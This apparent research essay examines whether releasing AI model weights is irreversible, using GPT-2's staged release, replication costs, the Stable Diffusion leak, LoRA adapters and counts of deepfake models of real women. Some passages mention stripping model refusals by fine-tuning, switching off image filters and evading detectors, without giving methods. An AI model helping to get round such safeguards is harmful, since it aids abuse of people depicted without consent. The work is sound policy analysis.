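# Is the release of an AI model a single irreversible moment? Evidence from staged access, leaks, distillation and derivative models

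## The claim that releasing a model is one irreversible act

To release an AI model is to let people outside the organisation that trained it use, study or copy it. Developers, governments and researchers have argued over how far a release should go since at least 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps instead of all at once. Much of the argument rests on the claim that a developer who publishes a model can never take it back. People who make this claim usually contrast it with the way a few companies or states gain control over AI, which they say happens slowly, with no single day that marks the change. Both claims shape policy, and both can be tested against what has happened to real models since 2019.

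### Weights and access

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, or more than a trillion. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Copying the files costs almost nothing, but developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

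Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Customers use an app or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. With API access, the developer can watch for abuse, tighten a filter, ban a customer or shut down the service.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers of these models publish the weights without the training data or training code, and that some attach restrictive licences, so the common label "open source" is often inaccurate.

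Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A hospital can fine-tune a general model to take medical notes. The same technique can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can try this without permission. Some companies also sell fine-tuning through an API, but their customers must work within limits the company sets.

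### The claim in its strongest form

The argument that releasing a model is irreversible starts from the fact that a developer cannot recall copies of the files once people have saved them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. Saved copies also make flaws harder to fix. If a closed model has a dangerous flaw, its host can correct it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it.

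The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took this view in July 2026. Monitoring, user bans and withdrawal all depend on control over access, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these options as "lost permanently" once the weights are released. Supporters of open models mostly agree. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the benefits of open weights at length and also calls their release irreversible.

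A developer who withholds a model's weights can therefore publish them later, but cannot withdraw them once they are published. This matters because the model's dangers may come to light only after release.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this claim most strongly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare model weights to a manual for making biological weapons. Once such a manual is public, it is "irreversibly proliferated", and anyone can exploit it indefinitely. They suggest that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because publication also gives them to terrorists, who are much more likely to use such weapons. They propose an international agreement against publishing any model above a set level of ability, such as that of an expert virologist.

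An agreement of that sort needs an act that governments can define and detect, and publication seems to qualify, because a company decides to publish and then uploads the files publicly on a known date. The strong claim therefore goes beyond the fact that nobody can recall a file. It also assumes a decision and a visible event with a large and lasting effect.

### The contrast with entrenched control

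Control over AI becomes entrenched when a few companies or states hold the capable systems and everyone else depends on those systems but cannot dislodge their owners. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes this as a drift that nobody planned, produced by many decisions, most of them well meant, that compound. Frontier training costs billions of dollars, computing power is scarce, and universities barely have access to the systems that grew out of their own research.

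People who want to restrict open release and people who want to widen it both draw on this contrast. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". The reasoning is that nobody can monitor how a model is used after publication. Compared with that danger, a slow build-up of corporate or state power can seem easier to fix, because courts, competitors and voters will have time to correct it.

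People can favor restricting release and still oppose a monopoly on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea of a single government project to build superintelligence because they think rivals would respond with sabotage or worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks also co-wrote, warns that a government trying to keep AI within a trusted minority could overcorrect and open the way to an entrenched totalitarian regime.

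Advocates of decentralisation see entrenchment as dangerous because there is no clear moment that forces anyone to stop and object. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks grants that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if its dangers emerge only after release, but still thinks that permission to publish should be the default. Brooks argues that each cautious restriction leaves users more dependent on a handful of firms, leading eventually to "digital feudalism". On this view, a restriction needs solid evidence because it also does great harm, though that harm is harder to see.

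Concentration can also happen through a deliberate decision on a specific date, such as a merger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers a proposal to combine the Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) into one. Hadshar and Davidson judge that this would probably do more harm than good, because at the extreme it could let a small group seize power permanently, but they are very uncertain. They also doubt that promises to sell access widely and submit to oversight would be a reliable safeguard, because a lone project could break them with no competitor to punish it.

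### A gradient in place of two boxes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) offers the main alternative to a choice between "open" and "closed". Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, reviewed how developers released systems between 2018 and 2022 and sorted the methods into six levels. The right-hand column below adds what a developer at each level can still take back.

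| Level | What people outside receive | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples of output | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions, or access for more people, step by step | The stages still to come |
| Hosted | An app or website for entering prompts | All further use |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | All further use, customer by customer |
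| Downloadable | The weights | No copy already made |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | No copy already made |

A developer can gate a model at several of these levels by screening the people who ask to download it or use it on the developer's servers. Gating works fairly well on a server because the developer can revoke a password. Solaiman considers it unreliable for downloads, since approved researchers can send the files to colleagues, but still thinks it has some value as an obstacle.

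Towards the open end of the gradient, outsiders can audit and research a model more easily, but the developer has less control over harm. Towards the closed end, a few well-funded organisations keep the power to decide what the model does and whom it serves. Staged release differs from the other five levels because it describes how access changes over time, while they describe the access available at a given point. GPT-2 began as a staged release and ended as a download, so the level at which a developer announces a model may be a poor guide to its final level.

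The gradient only partly refutes the one-moment claim. It shows that access comes in many degrees, but the right-hand column changes abruptly between API access and download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, accepts that access is a spectrum but places the critical boundary at this point. A developer can update filters, revoke access or shut the system down on the closed side of that boundary, but not on the open side. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise rejects the open–closed choice but accepts that nobody can recall released models.

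*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the gradient, raises a more serious difficulty for the strong claim by separating availability from access. A model is available once its files are online, but people have access to it only if they can afford to run it, have the skill to operate it and find it useful for their purpose. The paper describes release as setting the initial conditions for access.

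By their figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights, required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, even with its weights compressed. That is $200,000 before the cost of the servers, though renting the hardware lowers the entry price. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a single chip, and some of them on a personal computer. How many people an open model reaches therefore depends partly on what others do after its publication, such as shrinking it or building a simple interface for it. Solaiman and colleagues note that easy interfaces also help malicious users who lack technical training.

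### Marginal risk

If effects depend on so much besides the release, judging a release fairly requires considering its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other means already allow. Kapoor and colleagues introduced this idea for deliberate misuse of open models, with closed models and older technologies such as web search as the baseline. A model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk if free tools already do this well, but the first open model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen might add a great deal.

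Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most studies did not clearly measure the added risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations of open models still lack a systematic comparison with a baseline.

Even a careful comparison has limits, because it is made on one day and the model stays in use afterwards. Other people may fine-tune away its safeguards, or its reasoning ability may make an old kind of misuse practical; the *Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1 as its example. Developers can try to anticipate such changes, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it tested its gpt-oss models before publishing them, but they must guess at techniques that do not yet exist.

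The baseline also moves, because every published model adds to what "existing models already allow" and so makes the next one look less consequential. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a substantial one. Suppose that ten releases each raise some risk by 3 per cent over the previous level. A regulator who tolerated 5 per cent per release would approve all ten, and the risk would end up about 34 per cent higher without anyone having approved an increase of that size.

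### Gradual does not mean reversible

The speed of a release and its reversibility are separate properties, though both sides tend to assume that sudden changes are irreversible and gradual ones are reversible. A company can suddenly cut off an API and restore it the next morning. It can also widen access to a hosted service over a year and then narrow it again. Publishing weights is sudden and, for those weights, irreversible.

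The remaining combination, gradual and irreversible, is easy to overlook. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case of it in the same work that treats publication as a point of no return. In their account, companies hand over decisions to AI systems because competitors who do so move faster. Managers stop practising the skills that the systems replace, and companies need more systems to keep up with the ones they already have. Eventually society depends on these systems as it does on the power grid and cannot switch them off. Each step saves time or money and seems sensible at the time. Their concern is people losing control to machines, but dependence on a few suppliers could become irreversible in the same way.

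A process like this may have no single irreversible step. A firm could reverse any one of its decisions in the month it makes it, and still find after ten years that it can't afford to reverse them all. Evidence that AI spreads gradually therefore doesn't prove that anyone can reverse its spread, and slow entrenchment doesn't guarantee that there will be time to correct it.

### Four questions, and what depends on them

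The one-moment claim bundles together several properties that can come apart, so it helps to put four separate questions to each case:

1. Did anyone decide on the step?
2. Could outsiders see it?
3. Could anyone undo it?
4. Did it settle the effects in the world?

Under the strong claim, the answers for the deliberate publication of a powerful model are yes, yes, no and yes. The answers differ when a model gets out in other ways. If a spy copied a closed model's weights, the developer would not have decided to release them and the public might never hear of it, yet the copy would be just as hard to recall. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Models have leaked, however. Meta's LLaMA did so in 2023, after Meta had released it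 only to approved researchers.

In the third question, "undo" can refer to the files or to their consequences. Nobody can delete every copy of a published model, but its consequences may shrink if defenders repair the weaknesses it is used to exploit or if its users switch to better models.

The opposing, incremental view is that capabilities spread through many steps, and publishing a given set of weights is only one of them. If this is right, withholding a single release achieves less than its defenders suppose, because a comparable model soon arrives from somewhere else. In AISI's tests of cyberattack skills, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. These results cover only cyber skills and don't show whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in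 April 2026. With a lag this short, a developer who withholds weights delays access to comparable capabilities by months, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves regard nonproliferation as a way to gain time for society to become more resilient, not as a permanent solution.

Their proposed red line still has some force. If no open model can yet do what an expert virologist does, the first developer to publish one that can adds far more risk than the tenth, and a delay at that threshold could matter a great deal. But the incremental view also implies that proliferation, like concentration, can advance without anyone deciding on it, through a leak, cheaper hardware, small add-ons made by hobbyists, or rivals who train their own models on a closed model's answers. An agreement about publishing does not address this. To the extent that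 it happens, the contrast with entrenched control no longer holds, and those who want to prevent dangerous proliferation face the same problem Konwinski sees in concentration, a series of reasonable steps with no obvious place to stop.

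## GPT-2, 2019: one model released in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI began releasing GPT-2 in steps so that it could stop partway. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more in coherent English, although it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version at first. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

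Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who study language processing reacted mostly negatively when OpenAI held back the full model. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to publish everything. A reply in the same publication, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

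### Four sizes in nine months

A language model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, and larger models generally write more coherent text. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, each two to three times as large as the one before, and released them from smallest to largest.

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version published | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
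| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement for others to copy, and a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The models are the same.)

OpenAI released each version of GPT-2 as a download, so it could reconsider only the versions it had not yet released. By contrast, companies that now give a few customers early access to a hosted model can still revoke that access.

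OpenAI knew in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss when researchers should hold work back. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest one but much less than the largest, and that many groups could already train something similar. By then it had a more definite purpose for waiting: to study the effects of each version before deciding on the next. In August OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

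Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's full account of the episode in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They hoped the delay would give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more skeptical of what it reads.

### Early access by contract

OpenAI arranged early access to the unpublished versions for outside research at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, while others used a secure interface that returned text on request.

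The agreement permitted only internal research. A partner could not pass the model to anyone else, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Either side could end the arrangement with 30 days' notice, though giving notice would not itself delete the partner's copy of the model.

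These terms took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. They also acknowledged that each additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely. The arrangement also weakened the evidence, because much of what OpenAI learned about its own model came from researchers who needed its approval to publish.

### What the studies found

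Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether people believe news stories written by GPT-2. In early tests they gave the model the opening of a *New York Times* article, generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the chosen stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two largest versions around 75 per cent, which was statistically similar to the real article. A propagandist would also choose the best drafts, but these tests don't show how credible the average draft was.

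A second study therefore removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions, all from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, using a scale of 1 to 4 for each quality. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

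The average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Some readers noticed errors, and one pointed out that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others explained the errors away because the story seemed plausible overall. In the written comments, nobody suggested that the author was not human. But the study covered only one news topic, and it measured whether a story seemed credible, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

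To see what fine-tuning could add, researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism collected extremist writing from four ideologies (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They gave every copy the same neutral opening about the greatest danger facing the world, then analysed the vocabulary and topics of the resulting texts. The texts fell into clear groups by ideology, and each copy had quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, though some passages made the opposing side's arguments. The study showed that examining GPT-2 as published could not establish what it would write after someone else trained it further. It did not test whether the propaganda would recruit anyone.

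Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The Middlebury team used the detector built into GROVER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that generates and detects fake news. In a small sample, the detector's accuracy on machine-written text fell steeply after the team fine-tuned GPT-2. It still almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so the researchers argued that an account would merit suspicion even if only one or two per cent of its posts were flagged as fake.

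OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. The detector was right about 95 per cent of the time on text from the largest version of GPT-2. The test used equal numbers of human and machine texts, but machine text may be far rarer on a real website. If machines wrote 1 per cent of a million posts, and the detector were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI thought a practical system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

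The 95 per cent figure also depended on conditions that an adversary could change. Short texts were harder to classify than long ones. When a detector was trained on text generated with one method of choosing each next word, its accuracy could fall to the level of chance on text generated with another. Training on a more varied mix of text helped. OpenAI published the detector to support research but conceded that this would also help people evade it.

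OpenAI monitored public websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no one who seemed to be writing code to carry them out. Most showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, which suggests that warning about the model had drawn the attention of some would-be abusers. They had no comparable information about intelligence agencies or sophisticated criminals, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

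### The decision to publish the largest version

The average Cornell credibility score rose by 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million versions, but by only 0.19 points between the 774-million version and the largest. In November OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to publish the largest version.

OpenAI was assessing marginal risk against a moving baseline, since it compared the largest model, released in November, with one it had released in August. The gain over the 355-million-parameter version would have been larger, at 0.84 points, so the August release made the November release look safer.

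The average may also have been the wrong thing to compare, because someone who generates hundreds of stories and keeps the best ones cares about the top scores. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the largest version's story full marks on all three ratings, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. However, the earlier test with hand-picked stories had found little difference between the two models. The 0.19-point gap was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it to become so with more readers. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the two versions were equally persuasive.

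OpenAI now also knew that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 and that detection was not good enough to use alone. But it had seen no misuse, and the model had a growing number of useful applications, including tools that completed programmers' code and corrected grammar. Other developers had also released larger language models since August, so the model OpenAI was withholding was no longer exceptional. OpenAI released it partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

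OpenAI's posts list the factors it considered but do not give a credibility score or an amount of misuse that would have stopped the release. Without such a threshold, it is hard to tell whether the studies guided the decision or mainly reassured people who already expected to publish.

### Copies by other people

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them shared its caution. Hugging Face kept its large model private, and GROVER's developers at first held back their larger versions. But OpenAI struggled to learn how far other efforts had got and what they were able to produce, because laboratories rarely discuss unpublished work.

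That same month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices. Google supplied the computing power through a research programme. The team adapted GROVER's code and rebuilt the training data by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. On most standard tests their model predicted text about as well as the original.

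Gokaslan and colleagues argued that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to reproduce, and that two beginners had just reproduced GPT-2. They also thought defenders needed large models to detect the output of large models. Their release let anyone download a model of the same size and similar quality during the last part of OpenAI's nine-month delay.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had come close to doing this earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he described spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and using a large amount of free computing from Google. A copy he had already posted was slightly bigger than OpenAI's May release and was briefly the largest public GPT-2. He promised to publish the full-size model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

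Leahy spoke for about an hour with three OpenAI employees and came away better informed but unconvinced. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that quotes his posts at length, a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then changed his mind. The argument that persuaded him mostly concerned future models: someone would eventually build one that really was dangerous, and researchers would need an established habit of respecting each other's requests to wait. Leahy decided to help set that precedent.

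His model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares it with OpenAI's using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's model scored 8.63 on one standard test, and his scored 109.47. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, although someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model. Some commenters on LessWrong therefore called his restraint symbolic, and Leahy agreed.

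Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper closely, but mistakes in his training set-up and details missing from the paper spoiled the result. Replicating a model takes skill and luck as well as money, while downloading the weights gives someone the exact model at once. OpenAI's delay therefore did keep GPT-2 from people who couldn't have built it, at least until the Brown students published the weights of their replica.

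A delay that depends on several independent groups is fragile for the same reason. If five groups can each publish a copy and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem, in which the group most willing to act decides for the rest, the unilateralist's curse. The LessWrong discussion praised Leahy for avoiding it by consulting others first. His decision to hold back delayed publication by a couple of months at most, because the Brown students chose to publish.

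### The falling cost of a copy

The price of reproducing GPT-2 continued to fall. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, trained the 1.5-billion-weight version in 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) gives the cost as $672 and attributes the drop to better hardware, software and data.

Dividing the Brown students' $50,000 by $672 gives a 74-fold fall in just under five years. To find the yearly rate, one looks for the number that gives 74 when raised to the power of 4.9:

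(50,000 ÷ 672)^(1/4.9) ≈ 2.4

The cost thus fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Counting from February 2019 instead gives about 2.2, based on Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's own training run cost about $43,000 (32 specialised Google chips running for a week at $8 an hour each). These costs cover only the computing time for a successful run, not wages or failed attempts. Karpathy also had five more years of published methods to draw on.

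Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that by January 2026 he could match GPT-2's overall score on 22 tests in about three hours for $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By March it was $48, according to the documentation for *nanochat*, his software for these runs. These later runs produced different models with equal scores, but equal ability is enough for most purposes.

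When the cost falls 2.4-fold a year, it roughly halves in nine months. That did little to undermine OpenAI's staged release, which was vulnerable because several groups could already afford a copy in 2019. A permanent ban is much harder to sustain against this decline, because someone with a tenth of the necessary budget can afford a copy after about two years and seven months, and someone with a hundredth can after a little over five years.

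Models that cost more to train are better protected against replication. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* compares the $672 Karpathy spent with the $100 million needed to train GPT-4. If training costs fell at the same rate as GPT-2's, a $100 million model would take almost nine years to reach the $50,000 of computing that two students obtained in 2019, though a well-funded company wouldn't need to wait that long.

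### Knowledge gained or time lost

The argument for OpenAI's staged release is that the pauses allowed time to gather evidence before the company's next irreversible choice. In February, nobody had good data on how credible GPT-2's stories were, how well extremists could adapt the model or how reliably software could detect its output. By November, there was at least some evidence on each. Other laboratories copied parts of the process, and OpenAI gave them a contract to use as a starting point.

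But the research did not depend entirely on withholding weights. Anyone could use the sample texts OpenAI published in May to work on detection for all four sizes. Partners could have run the same fine-tuning and credibility studies after a full release. Withholding mattered only because it let OpenAI act on bad news, and that option lost most of its value when the Brown copy appeared. There is little sign that the public used the time to adapt, and detection was still inadequate when OpenAI released the last version.

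Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, is one of the release's more severe critics. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) suspects that the slow release increased the number of copies because it annoyed people who wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown paper openly challenged OpenAI's strategy, which fits this explanation. But GROVER, one of Clark's examples, was also partly withheld, so OpenAI's decision seems to have provoked some researchers and persuaded others. Without an immediate release to compare against, we can't tell which effect was larger.

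In hindsight, Clark finds that all the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019 did happen, but mostly much later and with far better models, and that up to 2024 they had done less damage than the company feared. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing low-grade text to earn money online. Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong by imagining an adversary as skilled as itself. Few such adversaries exist, and large-scale misuse became possible only with interfaces that anyone could use.

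This weakens both sides of the 2019 dispute. Publishing GPT-2's weights was irreversible, but it did not determine how language models would affect the internet. Watching the smaller versions for nine months could not show what those effects would be, because the important ones came from models that did not yet exist. The lack of visible misuse in November was accurate information about GPT-2 but little help in predicting the effects of its successors.

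Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019, a deliberately high figure, and $500 in 2024. He concludes that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years. Karpathy's run a month later cost slightly more than $500, and the price probably took a little longer to fall a hundredfold, but this hardly affects the argument. Clark's argument applies to control over a fixed level of ability. A government might still control the newest and most expensive models, provided it accepts that each one will eventually become cheap to match.

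Even then, Clark is wary of giving governments the power to do it. He thinks they seldom give powers back, so any authority people grant them today becomes the minimum for the future. He has therefore grown sceptical of licences for AI developers and of rules that make large open models harder to deploy. He still favours one proposal from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor the capabilities and social effects of AI, because good measurements would be useful whichever forecast proved right.

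Clark's warning reverses the usual contrast, because here the restriction is irreversible. He offers less evidence for this than for the falling cost of training. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for discouraging the building of reactors, which is different from claiming that nobody could later reduce its powers. Still, GPT-2 illustrates the mistake he warns about. If he is right, a licensing law passed in 2019 to keep such models out of the wrong hands would probably still be in force in 2026, when anyone could train one for $48.

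## Stable Diffusion, 2022 onwards: effects that grew through small add-on models

The harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 mostly came years later and through other models. One was Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into an image. The London start-up Stability AI officially released it in August 2022, and Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the research. People were using the model to make fake pornography even before the official release. They made far more after hobbyists built small add-on files for it, each meant to produce one style, character or person.

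### A leak during a staged release

Like OpenAI, Stability AI released its model in stages, but it took weeks instead of months. More than 10,000 testers first used the model through a hosted service on the chat platform Discord. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, they were making 1.7 million images a day. The news site ActuIA reported that the company offered the model to about 1,000 researchers on August 10. Stability AI released it to everyone on August 22. Approved researchers could download the weights from Hugging Face, so the company had begun to give up control of the files before the public release.

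Someone leaked the weights before the public release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that users of the anonymous forum 4chan got hold of the model and made pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images of identifiable people) of celebrities, and it dates the incident to August 17. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted release, which fits that date only if hosted access began around August 5. The leak came a week after the release to researchers and about five days before the public release, which Stability AI had already announced, so it made the weights available earlier but didn't change the company's decision to release them.

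The official version had a little more training than the one given to researchers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a filter that removed unwanted images by default. Both relied on the user's cooperation. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who downloaded the model could easily switch off the filter and nobody could effectively enforce the terms of use.

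Kamachee and colleagues compare Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, an image model that OpenAI had released four months earlier and kept on its own servers. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, screened requests and suspended suspicious accounts. Some researchers got past these controls, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. The comparison suggests that Stability AI's choices mattered a great deal, but it can't show how much of the difference came from publishing the weights and how much from the unfiltered training data.

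Stability AI soon lost control over the release of the next version too. Later in 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own account, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, flagged the dispute publicly in *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied that the model continued research Runway had helped to create, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request. Within a few months, a leaker, Stability AI and Runway had each released a version of the model, and only the two companies had any right to do so.

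### How an adapter works

An image model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a separate correction, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. B might then have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W, so a program can add the two entry by entry. The 8 is called the rank of the update.

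- Entries in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- Entries in B and A together: (4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536
- Ratio: 16,777,216 ÷ 65,536 = 256

Training therefore finds 65,536 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million. At two bytes a number, the update takes up about 131 kilobytes and the full matrix about 34 megabytes. In general, a rank-r update to an n-by-n matrix is n/(2r) times smaller than the matrix, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the update. A real model has many matrices of different sizes, and whoever makes the adapter chooses which ones to adapt.

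The saving limits what an adapter can change. A reduces 4,096 inputs to eight numbers, and B spreads those eight over 4,096 outputs, so the correction can shift the result in only eight independent directions. That is enough for an adapter because Stable Diffusion can already draw faces, fabric and light, and the adapter only has to steer it towards a particular look or subject. Eight directions would be far too few to teach a model to draw from nothing.

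Because the original weights stay fixed, training an adapter needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, and hobbyists can do it on their own computers. A user can keep one copy of the base model and switch between hundreds of adapters, or add BA to W permanently and share the result as a complete model. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, reported that people trained 446,000 adapters on it in 2024. Developers used the same method on language models, including LLaMA in 2023.

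An adapter does nothing without a compatible base model. If anyone could recall the base, its adapters would stop working as well.

### Counting models of real people

Early sexual misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues write that within months, new personalisation tools and simpler interfaces had made anyone with a few photographs online a possible target. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the ready-made models of real people available for download.

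The three Oxford researchers began by collecting every model on Civitai that its uploader had labelled "Celebrity". Almost all of these were made to generate photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the model's title, so the researchers counted each one as a deepfake variant. They found 34,439 variants, and four in five were adapters. In total, the variants were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

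Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Film and television performers accounted for 46, musicians for 25, performers in adult content for 14 and internet personalities for 13. These 100 models had about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total, so demand extended far beyond the most famous people. More than 1,000 of the "celebrity" models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. About 2,800 people had uploaded at least one such model. Half had uploaded only one, and another user had uploaded 975.

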